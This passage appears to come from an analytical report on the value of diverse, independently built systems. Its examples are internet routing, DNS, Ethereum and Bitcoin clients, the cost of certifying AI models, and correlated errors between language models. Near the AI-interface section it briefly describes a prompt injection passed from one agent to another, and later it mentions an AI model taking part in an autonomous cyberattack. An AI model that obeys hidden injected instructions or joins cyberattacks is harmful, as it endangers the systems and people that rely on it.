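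Aviation and nuclear regulation are more alike in practice than on paper. Airbus and Boeing install dissimilar backups that no rule specifies, although Boeing decided that a second version of the main program was not worthwhile. In US nuclear plants, the dissimilar backup has often been existing equipment or an operator using a switch. Regulators in both industries have also been reluctant to accept numerical estimates of the probability that a single defect will make every copy of a program fail.

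## Shared interfaces with several implementations in the internet and blockchains

Airbus and Boeing put different designs inside a single aircraft, whereas on the internet the variety is between organisations, which each choose their own software. The programs work together because their makers follow the same protocol, a written set of rules for exchanging messages that serves as the shared interface. Makers often also share a suite of tests to check whether their programs agree.

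| Gain from running one program everywhere | What remains when several programs share a protocol |
|---|---|
| Testers concentrate on one program | Teams can reuse one another's test cases, but each program gets only its own users' hours |
| One user's fault report helps every user | It helps users of the same program, and everyone if the fault is in the protocol |
| One correction reaches everybody | Each team corrects its own program, and a change to the protocol needs every team |
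| Auditors learn one system | They learn the protocol once, and then each program separately |
| Systems at different sites work together | They still do, as long as every program interprets the protocol alike |

Even when models share an interface, splitting an audit among them can greatly reduce the chance of finding a fault in each one. In the health ministry's 1,000-hour audit, suppose half of the 150 hours needed to understand each triage model are spent on data formats and rules that all four models share. Learning four models then takes 375 hours instead of 600, which leaves about 156 hours to test each one instead of 100. The chance of finding the fault in a given model rises from 10% to 14%, compared with 57% if the ministry used only one model.

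### Several programs at the root of the domain name system

The internet's 13 root name servers are 13 addresses, at which twelve organisations answer queries from well over a thousand machines around the world. Each organisation chooses its own software. Most of them once used BIND, the oldest name server program still in wide use. NLnet Labs, a Dutch non-profit, later wrote a new program called NSD, partly to add variety at the root. RIPE NCC, the European address registry that runs the K root server, switched to NSD in 2003 and later mixed it with BIND and a Czech program, Knot DNS. Verisign, which runs two of the 13 servers, has its own program.

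In July 2015, BIND's maintainers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker crash a server with a single packet. An attacker who sent that packet to every root server could have stopped the machines that ran BIND, but not those that ran NSD. A computer that gets no answer from one root server tries another, so the root keeps working as long as some of the 13 do. Variety adds little risk here, because the programs only have to give the same answer to a simple question. But all the root servers publish the same file, so a mistake in it would appear on every one, whatever software it ran.

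### A malformed message between routers

Neighbouring networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. Their routers keep a session open, and if it closes, each router discards every route it learned from the other. The original rules required a router to close the session when it received a malformed message. Since 2015, the rules have called for routers to discard only the damaged part or the affected route in most such cases.

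On 20 May 2025, a network in the middle of a path added a label to some routes that belongs only inside a single network, and the label's contents were all zeros. *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (Cartwright-Cox, 2025) reports that Cisco's IOS-XR and Nokia's routers mostly filtered the label out. Juniper's routers kept their own sessions open but passed the label on, and Arista's routers closed the session when they received it. Many of the carriers that sell internet access use Juniper, so some of their customers with Arista routers lost their connection, probably for up to ten minutes. Exchange points, where many networks meet, spread the label further because their servers typically run Bird, a program that does not support the label and so did not check it.

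Cartwright-Cox counted about 100 affected networks. His monitoring service, which normally receives 20,000 to 30,000 routing messages a second, received more than 150,000 a second during the incident.

The disruption would probably have been smaller if all the routers had been of any one of these makes. If all had behaved like Cisco's, the first to receive the label would have dropped it. If all had behaved like Juniper's, the label would have travelled everywhere without closing a session. If all had behaved like Arista's, the first router would have cut off its neighbour and the label would have gone no further. The disruption spread because routers that tolerated the message stood between its source and routers that did not. Uniformity would have been worse with a fault that made every router pass on a message and then fail.

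Juniper's setting protects the network that switches it on but harms that network's customers, as the network operator Niels den Otter pointed out on the day of the incident in a mailing-list thread, *BGP malformed update/attribute list* (2025). The incident also revived an argument over Postel's law, the old advice to be strict in what one sends and tolerant in what one accepts. Juniper's routers followed only the second half of that advice. APNIC's *Is 'Postel's law' causing protocol 'ossification'?* (2025) discusses the argument.

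### Validators, clients and the two-thirds rule

Root servers can differ for a while without much harm, but the computers that maintain a blockchain must agree exactly. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers copy and check. Its validators, who deposit at least 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) as a stake, take turns proposing blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks belong to the chain.

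Each validator depends on two programs, called clients. An execution client carries out transactions, and a consensus client handles blocks and votes. The main execution clients are Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon and Reth. The main consensus clients are Lighthouse, Prysm, Teku, Nimbus, Lodestar and Grandine.

Validators vote on a checkpoint in every epoch (6.4 minutes). A checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two thirds of the stake vote for it, and normally becomes final when they justify the next one too. Two conflicting checkpoints would each need two thirds, so validators with at least one third of the stake must have voted for both (2/3 + 2/3 − 1). The protocol destroys stake for such double voting, a penalty called slashing. In *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, Seri-Levi puts the cost of reversing a final block at two thirds of all stake, but by this calculation it is one third.

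The effect of a bug depends on the faulty client's share of stake.

| Share of stake on the faulty client | If the client stops working | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Under one third | Finality continues | The other clients finalize the correct chain |
| Between one third and two thirds | Finality stops | Neither chain reaches two thirds, and finality stops |
| Over two thirds | Finality stops | The invalid chain can become final |

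When Ethereum stops finalizing blocks, it still produces them, and developers have time for repairs. After four epochs without finality, the protocol begins an inactivity leak, which takes stake from absent validators at a growing rate. A validator absent for *t* epochs keeps roughly e^(−*t*²/2²⁵) of its stake. If 60% of the stake is present, it reaches the two thirds of the total needed for finality once the absent 40% has shrunk by a quarter, after about 3,100 epochs, or two weeks. If half is present, this takes about three weeks. When clients disagree, each side treats the other as absent, so both chains could eventually become final, but developers have weeks to prevent it. If the faulty client has over two thirds of the stake, they have about 13 minutes before its chain can become final.

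With four clients of equal size, finality survives the failure of any one client, but not of two at once. It would take six equal clients to survive two simultaneous failures. Client shares have to meet these limits on both layers, because a validator stops working properly if either of its clients fails.

### The wrong address on Holesky

On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, a test network where ether has no value. The upgrade required execution clients to read new validators' deposits directly from a contract, a program stored on the blockchain, whose address differs between networks. According to ETH Daily's summary of the Besu team's report, the specification gave only the main network's address, and nobody had a way to compare the clients' settings. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that Geth, Nethermind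 and Besu all had the wrong address. They accepted an invalid block that Erigon and Reth correctly rejected. Three separate teams made the same mistake because of one gap in a specification, much as programmers in N-version experiments made mistakes because of ambiguous wording.

ChainSafe, which develops Lodestar, had paired all its Holesky validators with Geth. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* describes how close the invalid chain came to being final. Forty-nine minutes after the upgrade, it had the votes of 65% of the stake. An unrelated bug in Lodestar had kept another 5% to 6% offline, which may have helped keep the invalid chain below the two thirds needed to justify a checkpoint. ChainSafe's developers fixed that bug before they understood the larger problem, so their validators voted for the invalid chain, and the bad checkpoint became justified with 71%. Lighthouse's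 developers had already switched off their validators, and at 23:24 UTC ChainSafe switched off its own, which held about 6% of the stake. If the 71% included all of ChainSafe's validators, switching them off was enough to bring the invalid chain back below two thirds.

Installing corrected clients did not repair the network. Validators that had voted for the invalid chain risked slashing if they now voted for the correct one, and most computers still offered the invalid chain to any that tried to catch up. At first the correct chain sometimes missed hundreds of scheduled blocks in a row, according to ChainSafe. CoinDesk's *Ethereum's Holesky Hits Finality After 2 Weeks as Pectra Testing Continues* (2025) reported that finality returned on 10 March, nearly two weeks after the upgrade. By then the leak had pushed out so many validators that the queue to leave would take about a year to clear.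 Beiko's *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (2025) gave this as the reason the network could no longer test some of Pectra's features, and the Ethereum Foundation opened a replacement.

As Nixo (2025) stressed in *Checkpoint*, the main network would not have failed in this way, because its address was in the specification. Holesky is better evidence of how hard it is to recover once most of the stake has backed a wrong chain.

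It also tested the consensus clients, which had rarely run for long periods without finality. Some Lighthouse nodes needed more than a terabyte of disk space instead of about 60 gigabytes, while Nimbus's use of memory and disk barely changed, according to the teams' accounts in *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*. ChainSafe decided to spread its validators equally across all five execution clients. The Besu team had been running five consensus clients but cut them to two because maintaining five configurations took too much time in an emergency.

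### Bugs in Reth and Prysm

Reth had been right on Holesky, but six months later it was wrong on the main network. A bug stored incorrect data in the tables from which Reth calculates a fingerprint of the whole ledger. On some computers the fingerprint later did not match the one in a new block, and Reth stopped. Reth's incident summary puts the first alert at 10:34 pm US Eastern time on 1 September 2025 and the first repair instructions just over nine hours later. According to EthStaker's *Reth Stalled on Block* (2025), repairing a computer took about 45 minutes, and a corrected version followed on 8 September.

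PANews' *Paradigm Reth client vulnerability causes some Ethereum nodes to be interrupted* (2025) reports that Reth made up 5.4% of execution clients. The figure is a share of computers rather than stake, but it is so far below one third that the distinction hardly matters. Owners who ran only Reth had to wait for repair instructions or install another client.

Prysm's failure came closer to stopping finality. The Fusaka upgrade took effect on the main network late on 3 December 2025, and about five hours later nearly all Prysm nodes became overloaded. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* traces the overload to votes from computers that were probably out of step with the network. Prysm rebuilt an earlier state of the ledger to check such a vote, and some machines were running more than 700 of these rebuilds at once.

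Voting participation fell to 75% of the stake, about eight percentage points above the level at which finality stops. Over 42 epochs, 248 of 1,344 scheduled blocks were missing. Prysm's developers published a workaround at 4:34 UTC, less than two hours after the trouble began, and participation passed 95% at 7:12. Owners only had to change a setting, because the installed version already contained the better method, which the developers had left off by default because the bug had not appeared in testing.

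Prysm then had about 23% of consensus clients and Lighthouse 48%, according to U.Today's *Ethereum Offline?* (2025), so the same bug in Lighthouse would have stopped finality. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, said that a delay of a few hours was fine and that "the thing to avoid is finalizing the wrong thing". But Prysm's developers cited an estimate that Lighthouse may have had more than 56% by 12 December, and attributed the increase to the incident. An outage in one client can therefore push users towards the largest one, closer to the two-thirds share at which a bug could finalize the wrong chain. These shares are estimates because outsiders must infer which client a validator runs.

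Geth, an Ethereum execution client, has been over that level. Its estimated share was around 80% in early 2024 and had fallen to roughly half by 2025.

Client shares understate the risk when one client's normal behaviour can overload another. In May 2023, some consensus clients, including Lighthouse, kept voting for old blocks when their execution clients stopped responding. The votes were valid, but as in the routing incident, some programs could not handle what others produced. Prysm and Teku exhausted their resources checking the votes. Prysm had only 33% of the network, yet participation fell as low as 30.7%. Finality stopped for four epochs on 11 May and nine on 12 May, then returned without intervention.

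Lighthouse kept working because it discarded the old votes. Prysm's developers conceded that this was the better choice that day, but argued that discarding the votes would have made matters worse if the chain had really split, because validators would have needed them to find the right branch. With a mix of clients, some will probably have the right design for whichever emergency comes.

Each extra client also brings its own bugs, which *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists separately for each client. To find disagreements early, developers maintain an executable version of the rules, publish common tests and run every client on them. *glamsterdam devnet 11* (2026) tracks which clients are ready for the next upgrade. These tests can't reveal a mistake in the rules they come from. They also leave out some conditions, which developers add on test networks. In September 2026, the plan for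 one such network, *glamsterdam-devnet-9 spec*, was to deliberately push participation below two thirds and watch the recovery.

### Bitcoin's single reference program

When Ethereum's clients disagree, a vote that falls short of a two-thirds majority alerts people to the problem. Bitcoin has no such vote. Computers called miners compete to add blocks, and each node follows the valid chain that took the most computing work to produce. If two programs disagree about whether a block is valid, their users can end up with different ledgers, and merchants using either ledger may accept payments that the other doesn't contain.

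In a June 2010 forum post, Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, opposed a second implementation as "a menace to the network", because the design depends on every node getting identical results. A written specification would not have removed the danger, since the original program contained accidental behaviour that other programs must copy exactly. For example, its routine for checking several signatures removes one item too many from a list. A program without that mistake would disagree with the rest of the network about which transactions are valid.

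Different versions of one program can behave like separate implementations. In March 2013, a Bitcoin miner running version 0.8 produced an unusually large block that many older nodes rejected, which split the chain in two. The block required more simultaneous record locks than the older nodes' database software allowed. Nobody had written this limit down as a rule, and version 0.8 had removed it by switching to another database. About 60% of the mining power was on the newer version, so the split could not resolve by itself. Developers asked large mining pools to go back to version 0.7, and after about six hours the chain accepted by older nodes overtook the other one. During the split, someone spent the same coins, worth about $10,000, twice.

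A staggered release would have limited the CrowdStrike outage, but it can be dangerous in a ledger because it temporarily creates two implementations.

In September 2018, a developer found a flaw in Bitcoin Core, as the reference program is now called, that would have affected nearly the whole network in the same way. An optimisation had removed a check that a transaction doesn't spend the same coin twice. In versions from 0.15 onwards, a miner could have used this to create bitcoins from nothing, and nodes running those versions would have accepted the block. The flaw had been in released software for about a year, but nobody had exploited it on Bitcoin's main network. Core's developers published a correction within a day or so. Some programs for Bitcoin Cash, a rival currency, had the same flaw because they were based on the same code.

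The best argument for one reference program is that a ledger's safety lies in its nodes agreeing. If all the nodes make the same mistake, there is still one ledger, and its users can correct it together. Bitcoin's users did so in August 2010, after someone exploited an arithmetic error to create 184 billion bitcoins. Nakamoto released a corrected program within hours, and miners built a replacement chain without the block that contained them. The argument is weaker when nobody notices the mistake, because identical programs can't reveal it by disagreeing. An exchange could guard against such mistakes by running a second, separately written program alongside Bitcoin Core and suspending withdrawals whenever the two disagree. If few miners used the second program, its own bugs could not split the mining power.

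### What a common interface does for AI models

AI models already have partly standardized interfaces. Many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its chat models. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives models a common way to use outside tools and data. A company that uses these formats can often switch suppliers by changing an address, an access key and a model name.

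But the formats define how a program calls a model, not how the model should behave. A shared test can show whether a root name server's reply is right or wrong. A protocol for triage models might require an urgency level from 1 to 5. A test could then confirm that every reply is a number in that range, but not that a patient on beta blockers with early sepsis should get a 2.

A standby model could pass that test and still disrupt a hospital. Suppose the usual model puts 10% of patients in the two most urgent levels and the standby puts 20% there. A hospital with 200 emergency patients a day would go from 20 patients in those levels to 40 on the day it switched, even though every message had the correct format. Instructions that staff have refined for one model may also work less well with another.

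The hospital can write part of the missing specification itself. It could collect past cases whose urgency its doctors agree on, then run both models on them before relying on the standby and again after every update. The cases would serve the same purpose as Ethereum's common tests, but only for patients who resemble those in the collection.

Two hospitals' triage models don't need to agree exactly, so a difference between them can't cause a split as it could in Bitcoin. Agents that pass messages to one another are closer to the routers in the May 2025 incident. Suppose an agent reads a document that contains a hidden malicious instruction, ignores the instruction, and forwards the whole text to an agent from another supplier. The first agent has protected itself but exposed the second, as Juniper's routers exposed Arista's. Router makers can agree on what a malformed label is and have their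 routers discard it. A protocol for agents can require them to mark which text came from outside, but it has no comparably exact definition of a malicious instruction.

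## How certification costs narrow the choice of AI models

A hospital can't switch to a standby triage model, even one it has tested, if the rules allow only approved products and the supplier never applied for approval. Approval costs much the same whether a product will serve ten hospitals or a thousand, so the burden is greatest for suppliers that expect few customers. American nuclear utilities complained of a similar burden when their regulator asked for dissimilar backups.

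### A fixed cost spread over unequal sales

Getting a triage model approved might cost its supplier $2 million. If the supplier earns $10,000 from each hospital's three-year contract, after the other costs of serving that hospital, it needs 200 contracts to recover the cost of approval.

The first supplier to win approval may have the market to itself for a year, and many hospitals that want a model that year will sign with it. A second supplier pays the same $2 million to apply but can compete only for the hospitals that are left.

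| Hospitals that sign | Approval cost per hospital | Supplier's gain or loss over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | $2,353 | Gain of $6.5 million |
| 200 | $10,000 | None |
| 150 | $13,333 | Loss of $0.5 million |

If the first supplier has signed 850 of the country's thousand hospitals, a second would lose money even if it won all the others, so it will probably stay out, however good its model is. If the hospitals were divided evenly among suppliers, the country could support five. In general, *N* hospitals that each contribute *m* can support at most *Nm*/*F* suppliers when approval costs *F*, so halving the cost of approval doubles the maximum.

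The first supplier's lead can shrink when contracts expire, and a rival approved in another country may already have most of the evidence it needs for certification.

### Certified components that many products share

US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard. Validation takes 6 to 24 months, according to *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021). Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) report in *sec-certs* that certification under FIPS 140 and similar schemes can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that critics have long considered this unfair to vendors with few resources.

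A vendor can avoid much of the cost by building somebody else's validated module into its product. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library, offered a module for this purpose. In December 2013 they announced that one of its random-number generators, which nobody seemed to be using, had a bug that stopped it from working at all. They decided not to fix the bug because changing a validated module would take considerable expense and effort.

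The best measurements of such reuse come from a different scheme, Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) traced references among 5,394 certified products. A smartcard maker can build on a certified chip and then has to prove only that it uses the chip in the permitted way. About 62% of smartcard products reused another certified product in this way. In November 2023, 23% of smartcards with valid certificates depended on at least one of the ten most relied-on products, all of them chips.

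The chip with the widest reach came from the German company Infineon, and 77 other certified products referred to it directly or indirectly. In a sample of references that Janovsky and colleagues checked by hand, about 70% meant that the product contained the whole component. The chip's software library had a flaw, later named ROCA, that let attackers work out a secret key from the matching public one. In 2017 the flaw led Estonia to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

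A buyer comparing smartcards would therefore have seen many certified products, but a large share of them used the same few chips. Reuse also has advantages, because the widely used components tended to have higher assurance levels and the certificates help investigators find which products contain a flawed chip. Outside smartcards and related devices, fewer than 3% of products reused a certified component. The smartcard industry has well-established rules for evaluating a product in layers, so high approval costs probably lead to shared components mainly where the rules make reuse easy.

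### Who has passed FedRAMP's route for AI

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for US agencies. Under its older process, a supplier had to assemble hundreds or thousands of pages of documents, hire an outside assessor and find an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, called sponsorship a barrier for many suppliers, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). The Department of Agriculture is sponsoring the AI company xAI for the highest level of the older process, which involves more than 400 security controls and perhaps a couple of years of work, as FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports.

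FedRAMP has been replacing this process with one called 20x, which needs no sponsor and measures security by outcomes. In August 2025 it also opened a priority route for conversational AI. To qualify, a service needed either demand from at least five of the largest agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and it had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. FedRAMP (2025) lists the full criteria. The route could therefore speed up approval for suppliers that agencies already wanted, but not for those that needed approval to win their first agencies.

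OpenAI was the first company on the priority route, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, expected the first three priority AI services to be approved at the Low level in January 2026 (GSA's *AI in Action*, 2025). On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its API and ChatGPT Enterprise had reached the next level, Moderate.

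By early November 2026 the list had grown. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports that Perplexity had become the first company with a Class C certification, roughly the old Moderate level, under the final 20x rules. ChatGPT and about a dozen other products had Class C certifications from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had a lower Class B certification. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

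These numbers support the view that cheaper approval brings in more suppliers, but they are weaker evidence of how many models agencies use. Perplexity's ordinary service offers other developers' models as well as its own, so adding a product to the list may not add a new model. Anthropic's Claude had earlier reached agencies through Amazon's approved cloud, which saved Anthropic an approval but tied the model to a dominant cloud company. FedRAMP also admits that it lacks data on how widely agencies use the pilot products.

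The first approved supplier has kept some of its lead. In 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement, due to start on 1 October, that gives agencies a 50% discount on OpenAI's models. An agency that wanted a different model for half its work would have to find one that was approved and similarly priced.

Agencies can also approve a product themselves. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services were using Grok, xAI's model, while xAI was still pursuing FedRAMP High authorization. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that ChatGPT and Claude were far more prominent than Grok in the government tools she heard about. Claude's prominence in those tools suggests that agencies consider more than which model was approved first.

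### What websites did when each vendor became a legal risk

Buyers also have fixed costs for each supplier. A bank that uses three AI suppliers has to check three contracts and three sets of security documents, so rules that make each check longer can lead it to keep fewer suppliers, even if the suppliers don't need regulatory approval.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a test. It limits how firms handle personal data, with fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Websites send visitors' data to outside vendors that place advertisements, host videos or count visits. When enforcement began on 25 May 2018, each vendor became a legal risk. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, browsing as a visitor from France.

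Within a week, the average number of vendors per site fell by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage share of all website-vendor ties and adding up the squares. The total rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, which is equivalent to a market shrinking from about 68 equal-sized vendors to about 58. In advertising, it rose by 25%. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and another advertising vendor and then dropped one, nearly all kept Google's.

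Both totals had returned to their old levels by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6% higher. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because websites outside Europe also changed their behaviour. Vendor use had been growing before the GDPR, so ordinary growth may explain some of the recovery and hide a lasting effect. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, which may have led websites to relax their compliance.

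The sudden drop is good evidence that buyers cut smaller suppliers first when each supplier adds legal risk. It is weaker evidence about AI models, because a website can remove an advertising vendor by deleting a few lines of code, while a hospital that has built its triage around one model may not be able to stop using it within a week.

### Documents and audits for AI developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which include most foundation models. They must prepare technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the largest models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

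The developer of a general-purpose model must also give companies that build products on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do. This includes the model's intended tasks, its permitted uses, the types of input it accepts and the kind and source of its training data. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the maker of a triage product will have to write its own technical file once those rules apply. The maker can use the model developer's documents for part of that file. If it adds a second model, it needs a second set of documents and has to repeat the tests that depend on the model.

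This arrangement probably favours large commercial developers, because one developer can write a single set of documents and give it to thousands of product makers. The Act exempts most developers of open models from these two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and basic information about its design and use. The exemption lowers the cost of releasing an open model, but a hospital supplier that builds on one may have to fill the gaps in the documents itself. A small supplier could reasonably choose a model that already comes with the documents it needs.

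Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed Senate Bill 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must hire an independent auditor every year. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a few models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

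The law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from audits, so the cost falls on the companies that can most easily pay it. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold and 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. The law also doesn't make buyers choose from a list of audited models, so its direct effect on the number of suppliers is likely small. But a bank's risk officers could start asking every supplier for an audit report, and a small developer would then need one despite its exemption.

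A shortage of auditors could also leave different developers' models with the same weaknesses. An auditor must be financially independent of the developer and experienced in the safety of the most advanced models, and Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that the leaders of six companies accepted outside audits in a voluntary White House accord, which may add to demand. If two firms audit every large developer with the same tests, all the developers' models could pass with the same blind spot, as four triage models did when one team audited them all.

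Technology trade groups argue that conflicting state laws add another fixed cost. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warns that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most. He is probably right about rules such as age checks, where state requirements are incompatible. The argument is less convincing for the most advanced models, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical thresholds. A developer that complies in the first two states needs only modest changes for Illinois until the Illinois audits begin.

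States' power to add such duties may depend on Congress. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would have barred new state requirements on audits, but on 19 November one of its sponsors released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Whether approval removes the bad options

A shorter list of suppliers can help if approval removes the worst ones. When more than half the products on a market are flawed, adding different products to a system can make some attacks easier, as in the motor controller with three encryption channels. Rejecting the flawed products reduces variety but makes the remaining variety more useful.

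Certification seems to select for quality to some extent. Janovsky and colleagues identified Common Criteria requirements that were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. But researchers have also found serious flaws, including ROCA, in products with high assurance levels. Vendors can also narrow what a certificate covers. One network camera's certificate assumed that its network connection was secure.

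In 2024, FedRAMP reviewers complained that they lacked proper documentation of a large Microsoft cloud service's security and could not vouch for it. The government approved it anyway, as Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*. A small supplier with the same gaps in its documentation might not have been approved, since few agencies would have been waiting for its product. If approval is stricter for newcomers than for established suppliers, it narrows the choice without making the remaining products safer.

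### Approval after each model update

AI suppliers replace their models every few months, so approving updates can cost more than the first approval. In the triage example, we assume that each supplier releases six updates during the three-year contract.

| Rule for updates | Approval costs over three years | Hospitals needed to break even | Equal suppliers a thousand hospitals can support |
|---|---|---|---|
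| No further approval | $2 million | 200 | 5 |
| A check of what changed, at $100,000 | $2.6 million | 260 | 3 |
| A partial review, at $500,000 | $5 million | 500 | 2 |
| Full approval, at $2 million | $14 million | 1,400 | None |

No supplier could afford six updates under the last rule. Suppliers would update less often, raise prices or leave the market, and hospitals would wait longer for corrections.

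Strict testing rules for model updates leave fewer suppliers in the market, but they also weaken each hospital's reason to stay with its current one. If a hospital must spend $20,000 testing any new model, including an update, and another $10,000 connecting a new supplier, then staying with its supplier through an update costs $20,000 and switching costs $30,000, a difference of $10,000. If the rules exempt updates from testing, staying costs nothing and the difference grows to $30,000.

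FedRAMP's approval of ChatGPT has worked more like the light rule. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies through the already approved ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of the company's advanced models took part in an autonomous cyberattack. FedRAMP mainly assesses how a service protects its data and controls access to it, and those protections can stay the same even when a new model behaves quite differently. An agency thus received a new model from its existing supplier, while a rival supplier still needed its first approval.

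Illinois requires developers to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers write the report themselves, so it should cost much less than a fresh approval and shouldn't delay an update for long.

Security certification has more experience with strict rules on updates. A Common Criteria certificate covers one fixed configuration, and any significant change needs further evaluation. *SoK* (2026), a review of why products fail these evaluations, describes certificates that predate the patch in the software a vendor ships or that cover a different processor, and a laboratory can't overlook either mismatch. Germany and the Netherlands require vendors to have the oldest component in a layered product re-evaluated every 18 months, but 23% of the German references that Janovsky and colleagues examined exceeded this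 limit, compared with 1% of the Dutch ones. Eight German certificates for a device used in healthcare networks relied on a smartcard whose own certificate had expired, in the latest case almost three years earlier.

### Making a second approval cheaper

A regulator could approve any model that does a defined job well enough, whatever its design. For triage, a health ministry could set a pass mark on a national collection of past cases. If this cut the cost of approval from $2 million to $500,000, a supplier would break even with 50 hospitals, and the 150 hospitals that the first supplier doesn't serve could support three more suppliers. The 20x process moves in this direction by replacing some narrative documents with measured outcomes, though it measures security and not the quality of a model's answers.

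The reference cases would also be reusable evidence, since the ministry would pay for them once and every supplier could use them. But a flaw that the cases don't test for could go undetected in every model, so the ministry would need to replace some cases regularly and keep others secret. Sharing tests makes different designs cheaper to approve, whereas sharing a certified component gives suppliers a reason to build the same thing, as the smartcard makers did.

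Governments can also recognise one another's evidence. Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own requirements. A separate Illinois bill would let a developer with a similar safety protocol meet one of its duties by agreeing to the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Either provision would save the most for developers that must comply in several places and have few customers in each.

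Buyers can create demand for a second design. If the ministry limited each supplier to 80% of hospitals, the remaining 200 would be just enough for a second supplier to recover its approval costs. Alternatively, the ministry could pay the $2 million for a second approval, or $2,000 per hospital. Hospitals could then lawfully use the second design as a standby, even if its supplier had few regular customers.

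Such a rule has to specify a different design as well as a different company. When IBM chose Intel's processor for its first personal computer, it insisted on a second manufacturer, and AMD made Intel's design under licence. This protected IBM if Intel's factories stopped, but a mistake in the design would have affected both companies' chips. Hospitals would be in the same position if two approved triage products were built on one foundation model.

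## How different the leading AI models are from one another

A second AI model protects a hospital only from the first model's mistakes that the second doesn't also make. Programs written by models from different companies often share faults, and the models' direct answers overlap too. Researchers measure this overlap in three main ways, which can give very different results for the same group of models.

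### Three measures of overlap

Agreement when both are wrong measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. It matters when a hospital uses one model to check another, because a matching wrong answer looks like confirmation.

Pairwise error correlation measures how much two models' mistakes fall on the same questions, whether or not they give the same wrong answers. It is 1 if they miss exactly the same questions and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. If both models have an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the second model is wrong on a share *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) of the questions that the first gets wrong. This share is the pair's beta factor, which is close to *ρ* when mistakes are rare.

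The co-failure rate is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong.

Suppose three models each answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. The table shows four ways their mistakes could overlap.

| How the mistakes overlap | Agreement when both are wrong | Pairwise error correlation | Co-failure rate | Questions that a majority vote fails to get right |
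|---|---|---|---|---|
| By chance, always with the same wrong answer | 100% | 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| All three miss the same 40, with the same wrong answer | 100% | 0.33 | 4% | 4% |
| All three miss the same 40, with random wrong answers | 33% | 0.33 | 4% | 4% |
| Each pair shares a different 40, with the same wrong answer | 100% | 0.33 | 0% | 12% |

Two models that share 40 mistakes have a correlation of 0.33, whether or not the third model makes those mistakes too. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves the general point that in a group of three or more models, the correlations between pairs can't determine the co-failure rate, which is how often every model is wrong at once. The co-failure rate limits the accuracy of any system that returns one of its models' answers, because such a system can't be right when every model is wrong.

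A low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee that a majority vote will do well. If each pair of the three models shares a different 40 mistakes, at least one model answers each question correctly. But the other two outvote it on 120 questions, so the vote is wrong more often than any single model.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It uses the answers behind two public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

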